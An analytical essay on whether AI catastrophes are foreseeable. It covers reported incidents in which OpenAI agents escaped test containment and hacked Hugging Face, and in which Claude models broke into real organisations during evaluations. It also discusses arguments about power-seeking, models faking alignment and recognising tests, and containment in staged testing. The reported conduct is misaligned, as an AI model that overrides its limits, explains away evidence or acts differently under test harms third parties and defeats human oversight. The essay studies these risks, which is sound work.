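On 16 November California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The next paragraph alleges that OpenAI is well aware that its models "do not behave predictably".

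These two claims are compatible. A zookeeper who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked cannot predict when the tiger will walk out or whom it will meet. The keeper can still foresee that somebody may get hurt, and the tiger's unpredictability is a good reason to lock the cage.

Foreseeing a kind of harm is much easier than predicting a particular event. In negligence cases, courts generally ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen roughly that kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. The harm does not have to have been likely. Suppose that on 7 July a careful team had estimated a 2% chance of a break-in at another company. The team would not have predicted a break-in, but a 2% chance would still have been a strong reason to delay the tests until the agents had no route to the internet.

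Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reports that California's case relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. Because the case does not rest on negligence, a court may decide it without settling how foreseeable the attack was. The attorney general also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That would be strong evidence that the attack was foreseeable if many of those incidents happened before July, but much weaker evidence if most happened after.

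Smalley quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had been open about the incident and that the lawsuit singled it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". The quoted response does not address foreseeability. If the labs had identified the challenge before July, that would help California more than OpenAI. In its technical report, OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

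### Anthropic's incidents and the open door

Anthropic began checking its own records after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests, and the company disclosed a fourth in September. In each test, Claude had to find secret information on a fictional target's machine. The instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In one case Claude attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target.

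Each of these runs involved a single agent with nobody to talk to, so a break-in does not require communication. However, these agents had an easier start, because a human mistake had already left a way out open for Claude, while OpenAI's agents had to find their own.

No test of Claude alone could have revealed that mistake. But testers can expect that someone will eventually misconfigure something, and plan for it without knowing who or when. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every possible internet connection before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

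At first Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because Claude kept writing that everything it saw was simulated. Anthropic withdrew this judgement in September. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying case, had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the case with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model usually carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the biased reasoning and the recklessness in earlier models.

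A separate case suggests that the misconfiguration did little more than provide an opportunity. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. The model took unauthorised actions in that test too.

Anthropic says that its pre-release tests did not lead it to expect the incidents. It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Running more of the usual tests would have been an inefficient way to find the problem. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems, so a random sample of 3,000 of those runs would have had only about a 12% chance of including at least one of the six. The behaviour was rare across all the tests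 because the conditions for it were rare. When Anthropic later recreated those conditions deliberately, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time.

### Hindsight in both directions

People who know how something ended tend to overestimate how likely that ending was. A list of missed warnings strengthens this bias because it leaves out similar warnings that proved harmless. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving in a test where the task was to attack software, and they let the test continue. Whether that was a mistake depends partly on how often similar warnings had proved harmless, and OpenAI has not published that figure.

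This defence is weaker for the decision to resume testing on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of a service that was supposed to help contain them. It had fixed the flaws it found, but the tests were meant to measure how well the models could find new ones. OpenAI could have asked what would happen if the models found another flaw, even without knowing about Hugging Face.

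People's interests also distort their accounts, since a company facing lawsuits benefits if the attack seems unforeseeable and a prosecutor benefits if it seems inevitable. Much of the evidence of early warnings comes from OpenAI itself and counts against the company, so it deserves more trust than the company's description of the attack as a rare coincidence. The outside investigation cannot settle whether the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI set its scope and left out the events of May and the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

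A fairer check would be to give security experts OpenAI's records up to 7 July, with the names removed, mixed with records of similar tests that ended harmlessly, and ask which tests they would have stopped. If they could not pick out ExploitGym, OpenAI's description would seem much more plausible.

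## Which claim does the argument for catastrophic AI risk need?

After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI could still stop its agents, repair its systems and try again. Arguments about catastrophic AI risk concern a failure after which nobody could do that. In terms of combined capabilities, the argument goes like this:

1. An AI system could cause a catastrophe only if it had a certain combination of capabilities, and developers may well build such a system.
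2. Before anyone uses that system, the evidence covers its separate capabilities and some smaller combinations of them.
3. This evidence does not put a low enough limit on the harm that the full combination might do.
4. The full combination first matters in circumstances where nobody can correct a failure.

If all four are true, then nobody can be assured that the system is safe when it first matters.

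How low a limit is "low enough" depends on the stakes. A company might release a restaurant guide that gives bad advice once in a thousand uses, but few people would accept a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction. Besides test scores, a developer could also use knowledge of how the capabilities combine, so the third premise is true only if that knowledge is missing or inadequate.

### Where the premises come from

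The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a well-known version of the first premise. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is concerned with systems that have three properties together:

- **Advanced capability:** the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning:** it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
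- **Strategic awareness:** that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

The danger Carlsmith describes needs all three properties. A program that designs better drugs than any chemist but cannot plan will not plan to stop its operators from switching it off, and neither will a planner whose model of the world leaves out its operators. Carlsmith says there are other reasons to worry about AI, so the first premise is best applied to one kind of catastrophe at a time.

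The main source for the fourth premise is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that developers must get alignment (making a system do what they intend) right on the "first critical try". He says they can learn a great deal from weaker systems whose failures will not kill anyone, but once a system can kill everyone, a bad enough mistake leaves nobody to learn from it. Some of his examples combine capabilities, such as a system that can design molecular machines, get onto the internet without permission and pay a person to mix the ingredients.

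The same difficulty is central to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. One comparison they use is a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but cannot reach once it is in flight.

The fourth premise is trivial in one sense, because if AI systems ever become able to kill everyone, there will be a first time that somebody runs such a system. The important question is how much that occasion differs from everything before it. Before the first jumbo jet flight with paying passengers, for example, crews had already flown the same type of aircraft many times without them.

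### Trying the five claims

The claim that effects do not add is too weak to support the third premise, because a locksmith and Spera's algorithm can both predict combinations whose effects do not add. The claim is also unnecessary, because two effects can add exactly without anyone knowing beforehand that they will, as with the two blood-pressure drugs.

Non-additivity defeats one argument for safety. Suppose a developer estimates that each of ten capabilities alone adds 0.01 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, and concludes that together they add 0.1 points. Ten capabilities have 1,013 possible interaction terms, and the developer has assumed, so far without giving a reason, that these sum to zero. Non-additivity does not prevent a developer who has a good reason for that assumption, or who knows the interactions, from estimating the combined risk.

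Strong emergence would support the third premise, but it is a weak basis for the argument. An AI model runs on ordinary computer chips. For its behaviour to be strongly emergent, the chips would have to depart from the physics that governs them elsewhere once the program became complex enough. Engineers could look for such a departure by checking a calculation step by step, but there is no good reason to expect they would find one. The argument needs only that developers cannot predict the result before they have to make a decision, even if Broad's archangel could.

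If behaviour is weakly emergent, testing the parts is not enough, but running the whole system might be. The argument then also needs the claim that nobody can run the whole system both safely and realistically beforehand. Running the R pentomino is harmless, but running a dangerous AI system to see what it does could cause the harm the test was meant to detect. Yudkowsky thinks that a system much smarter than people could probably escape even if people only read its outputs. Even if a system's behaviour is weakly emergent, it may not be hard to predict whether any of it will be catastrophic, which is the one thing a developer needs to know.

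Context-dependent parts are closer to what Yudkowsky has in mind. He argues that a system cannot seriously consider overpowering its makers until it has a real chance of succeeding, and no test of a weaker system includes that situation. But context dependence is not quite enough for the argument either, because if developers knew how a model's behaviour changes with its opportunities, they could allow for it, as the parents of the child who runs wild can.

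The remaining claim is ignorance of the composition rule. The argument needs a specific version of it, that the people deciding whether to go ahead do not know enough about how the capabilities combine to justify doing so, and will not find out in time. They may not know because of context-dependence or weak emergence, or simply because nobody has done the experiments.

### Well enough, by the right people, in time

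How well is well enough? Suppose a developer has a theory of how capabilities combine, and the theory puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million. The developer is 95% sure that the theory applies to the new system, and thinks the chance would be 1 in 100 if it does not. The overall chance is then

$$0.95 \times 0.000001 + 0.05 \times 0.01 \approx 0.0005,$$

or about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the theory does not apply, so a more refined theory that gave one in a billion would hardly help. To bring the total down to about 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to be 99% sure that the theory applies.

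That kind of confidence usually comes from a record of correct predictions. Katzir and colleagues predicted the effects of 115 antibiotic mixtures before testing them, which is a good reason to trust their rule on the next mixture of similar drugs. Nobody has a comparable record for combinations of dangerous AI capabilities.

The missed warnings at OpenAI showed that it is also not enough for someone to know about a risk. Governments and rival companies have to make decisions too, and they have less information. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' claims about loss of control are too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. She wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and companies can try one another's methods.

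Yudkowsky says explicitly that alignment is possible in principle, but he thinks time is short. If people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing all the simple ideas that work in practice, he thinks they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Nobody has that textbook, and he expects that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident upper bound on the risk even for the coming months, because AI systems that improve AI might suddenly produce something able to overpower a state.

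The third premise therefore looks true at present. Cotra reports that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems would try to undermine human control, and that good scores on alignment tests may only mean that the models learned in training to do well on those tests. Experiments on learned skills have shown that a model's scores on separate skills may be a poor guide to how well it combines them. Forecasts of how a known model will do with a known scaffold are much better, but they concern ordinary coding tasks, where a wrong forecast does little harm.

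This claim is about what people know in 2026, and research could make it false. That is a strength, because a premise that the effects are unpredictable in principle would give nobody a reason to do the research.

Ignorance of the composition rule is also a reason for alarm only together with the fourth premise. Nobody can derive all the effects of a new medicine from its ingredients, but doctors manage because they can try it on a few volunteers, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary.

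### Unpredictable steps and predictable outcomes

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defends a much stronger kind of unpredictability. He argues that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than people, even if they know its final goals. According to his proof, a person who could accurately predict a superintelligent system's decisions could make the same decisions, and would therefore be as smart as the system. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no such person exists.

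The proof rules out predicting every decision unaided, but not predicting some decisions or predicting with help. For example, someone who is bad at chess can find out all the moves of a deterministic chess program by running an exact copy of it. Yampolskiy himself accepts that statistical predictions can do better than random guessing, although he expects them to work less well for very intelligent systems in unfamiliar areas.

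He concludes that unpredictability will forever make completely safe AI impossible, though people can still make AI safer. This does not follow from being unable to predict the steps. A careful player of noughts and crosses never loses, however clever the opponent, because the player has a reply to every possible move and doesn't need to predict which one the opponent will make. Yudkowsky allows that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at such a simple game, but expects it to win in any complicated area that people understand poorly, such as human psychology. He may well be right, but the difficulty then is that people don't know enough about the area to have a safe reply to everything the system might try.

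Complete unpredictability would also undermine forecasts of catastrophe, because nobody could infer that a system would seek power. Yampolskiy's partial answer is that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal and the great majority are unsafe. That would make harm likely if the system chose among them without regard to safety, but assuming that it would is already a prediction about how it chooses.

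Yudkowsky avoids the problem by separating steps from outcomes. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), he writes that he plays chess too badly to guess the champion Garry Kasparov's next move, and that his guess would be the same for a lesser grandmaster. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it leads him to expect Kasparov to win. Yampolskiy makes the same point about the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue, who did not know each move it would play but could predict that it would try to win.

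In *The Futility of Emergence* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that "emergence" is not an explanation by itself. He accepts statements that one thing emerges from another if a specific model follows, such as the statement that chemistry arises from interactions between atoms according to quantum electrodynamics. He objects to calling intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" without such a model, because believing this does not let anyone make new predictions. He suggests deleting the word "emergent" from a sentence and checking whether anything is lost.

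"Catastrophe is an emergent risk of combined capabilities" would do badly in that exercise. It would be more useful to say that a system able to find software flaws and copy itself could spread faster than people can repair the flaws. This statement names the two capabilities and describes how one helps the other. Someone could also test it by estimating the speeds of spread and repair, and might find that the claim is wrong.

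### "Not assured" and "likely"

The four premises support the conclusion that nobody can be assured of safety. Similarly, an aviation authority can refuse to certify an aircraft without showing that it would crash, and plenty of uncertified prototypes fly well. The conclusion is compatible with a 1% chance of catastrophe and with a 99% chance, so anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely needs separate reasons to expect it.

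In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out MIRI's argument that AI will not stop at human ability, that a superintelligent system will very likely pursue goals, and that those goals will very likely be the wrong ones. They therefore expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

The step about wrong goals is the most disputed. Yudkowsky's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, yet once people became intelligent enough, they invented contraception. He also gives a general reason to expect a system's abilities to advance faster than its alignment. Training can correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but a system with the wrong goals may do just as well as an aligned one in every training case, in which case training would not correct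 its goals.

Evolution is a single example, and Yudkowsky presents it as the only known one of its kind. It is also an imperfect guide to AI. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people will control many aspects of how they build AI systems. He does not think this settles the matter, because that control may not be good enough.

Carlsmith's own positive case relies on power being useful for nearly any goal. A system that plans well and understands its situation therefore has a reason to gain power, whether it wants to cure diseases or collect stamps. This is a rough composition rule that predicts something about the combination from knowledge of the parts, so it is inconsistent with the claim that the combination's behaviour is completely unpredictable.

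People can know enough to expect danger but too little to prevent it. For example, a beginner playing chess against Kasparov can expect to lose without knowing how to avoid it.

How strong the positive grounds are is a matter of judgement, and estimates differ enormously. Carlsmith breaks his argument into six premises, each conditional on the ones before:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build systems with the three properties.
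2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of those in use will seek power in ways that cause great damage, say over $1 trillion in all.
5. Some of this will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

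In 2021 he put the chance of all this happening by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to over 10%. Six premises with a 61% chance each would give about 5%, and six with a 68% chance each would give about 10%, so a modest increase in the probability of every premise is enough to double the overall probability.

Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic than Carlsmith. In 2022 he wrote that practically all of the difficulty lies in making it less than certain that everyone dies. They could both accept that safety is not assured, and they disagree almost entirely about the positive reasons to expect catastrophe.

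Someone can also think well of present systems and still reject any assurance about later ones. Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that he remains very worried about future ones.

### Will weaker systems teach people enough?

One common reply to Yudkowsky is that nobody will have to predict how the full combination will behave from its parts, because weaker combinations will come first, go wrong in smaller ways and show developers what to fix. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued similarly in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect that a system would have to work reliably on less important tasks long before anyone let it make consequential decisions, so one that took its instructions absurdly literally would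 fail early.

Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book made a related objection. The philosopher William MacAskill thought that sudden, very large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely. Clara Collier, in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that the claim that there is only one chance depends on a rapid takeoff in ability, which the book does not properly argue for. If the critics are right, the second premise understates the evidence, because developers will have long experience with systems that fall only slightly short of the full system before anyone builds it.

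Yudkowsky answers that some problems will not show up in weaker systems. In the terms Boogerd and colleagues use for cells, a weaker system is a simpler whole, and the parts may behave differently in the full system. Yudkowsky's main example is a system that deliberately acts more aligned than it is. If this problem appears neither unusually early nor unusually late, about half of superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after it, when developers can no longer take good behaviour at face value. To study those later problems in advance, developers would have to guess what they are, produce them artificially in a weaker system, and find solutions that still work in the stronger one.

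Even if progress is gradual, behaviour can change suddenly. For example, an accountant might be willing to embezzle only if she were sure of getting away with it. If her firm relaxed its controls a little every year, she could have a clean record for ten years and then steal in the eleventh. Her character would not have changed, and the controls would be no looser than anyone would have expected from the trend.

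The example assumes that the accountant judges her chances well. An accountant with worse judgement would try too early and get caught. Weaker AI systems may well make this mistake, just as the agents in July misjudged how OpenAI would check their answers. So there is some reason to expect clumsy attempts before a successful one, if systems become dangerous before their judgement becomes good.

The events of 2026 partly support both sides. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recall in an essay for the book's first anniversary that agents broke loose inside OpenAI two months before hacking other companies. Milder failures therefore came first, as the critics expected. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But the early failures did not prevent the later ones, and such warnings help only if people understand them and act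 on them.

The number of useful warnings also depends on the pace of progress. Suppose that, at the present pace, two years would pass between the first system able to do serious but repairable harm and the first able to do irreparable harm. If it takes three months to notice a failure, diagnose it and fix it, developers get eight rounds of learning. If automated AI researchers quadruple the pace of progress and each round still takes three months, developers get two. If the rounds speed up just as much, they still get eight. Much of the disagreement about weaker systems is about which of these two cases is more realistic, and the record so far is too short to tell.

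Experience with weaker systems is therefore evidence about the full system, and the more closely they resemble it, the better the evidence. But developers need a reason to think the next system resembles the last one in the ways that matter for safety. As the accountant example shows, a long record of good behaviour is not enough by itself.

### What each claim implies for testing

For now, the best reassurance is that AI systems still lack some of the capabilities a catastrophe would require. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less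 because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

If a catastrophe requires several capabilities and one is missing, the others cannot cause it, however they interact. This kind of reassurance doesn't require a composition rule. Testing capabilities separately is therefore more useful for showing that one is missing than for predicting what happens when they are all present.

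A test showing that a model lacks some capability rules out the model causing a given catastrophe only if three conditions hold. The capability has to be necessary, so that there is no other way to cause the catastrophe. The test has to bring out the model's full ability, which the first test of GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows failed to do. And the model must not get what it lacks from a user or another AI system.

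This reassurance also becomes harder to get as models improve. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR needed other evidence, such as the trend from earlier models, to conclude that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

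METR's reviews of another part of Anthropic's case show that judging a risk to be low is different from demonstrating that it is. In February, Anthropic argued that the risk from AI systems automating research was very low, but METR (2026) did not think the company's report adequately supported this. In November, with much greater access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

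Once no required capability is clearly missing, the tests that developers need depend on why the combination is hard to predict.

| Source of the difficulty | Separate tests | Tests of combinations | Whole-system tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects do not add, but the rule is known | Enough, if they measure what the rule needs | A check on the rule | A final check |
| Nobody knows the rule | Can show that a part is missing | The main way to find a rule and test it | Needed until the rule has a good record |
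| Parts change with context | May mislead | May mislead if the context is too simple | Needed, in conditions that the model cannot tell from real use |
| Only a run reveals the outcome | Supply the starting facts | Show what smaller systems do | The only direct answer, so containment is essential |
| Strong emergence | Cannot reveal it | Reveal only what emerges at that size | The only way to discover it the first time |

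A developer trying to learn an unknown rule should predict the results of new combinations before testing them, because almost any rule can be made to fit old results. The most useful combinations to test are those where a failure of the rule would be dangerous. Correct predictions about a hundred harmless combinations are weak evidence about a harmful one if it differs from them in a way that matters.

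If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a test of the whole system may reveal little. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher at OpenAI argues that this is already happening. He thinks models are becoming so aware of their situation that future experiments will show almost nothing new about how they would act without human constraints. "Almost nothing" may be too strong, since models may still not recognise some tests, and failing a test is informative even if passing is not. But his argument is a good reason to give passes less weight as models improve. Anthropic's risk report lists as limitations that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

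If the fourth premise is true, whole-system tests have a more basic problem. Testing a system that could cause a catastrophe is safe only if the system cannot break out of the test. The testers need a reason to believe this before they start, and that reason can come only from separate tests, weaker systems or knowledge of the containment. OpenAI's tests in July were meant to be contained, but the agents got out.

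Developers can reduce the danger by testing early, while the system still lacks something it would need to do irreparable harm, and by withholding things such as internet access, money and the ability to run copies of itself. They can then grant these one at a time and stop when something goes wrong. Each stage tests a slightly larger combination than the last. But the final stage gives the system the last thing it needed to do irreparable harm, so no earlier stage can test the full combination. For that stage, developers have to rely on what they know about how the parts combine.
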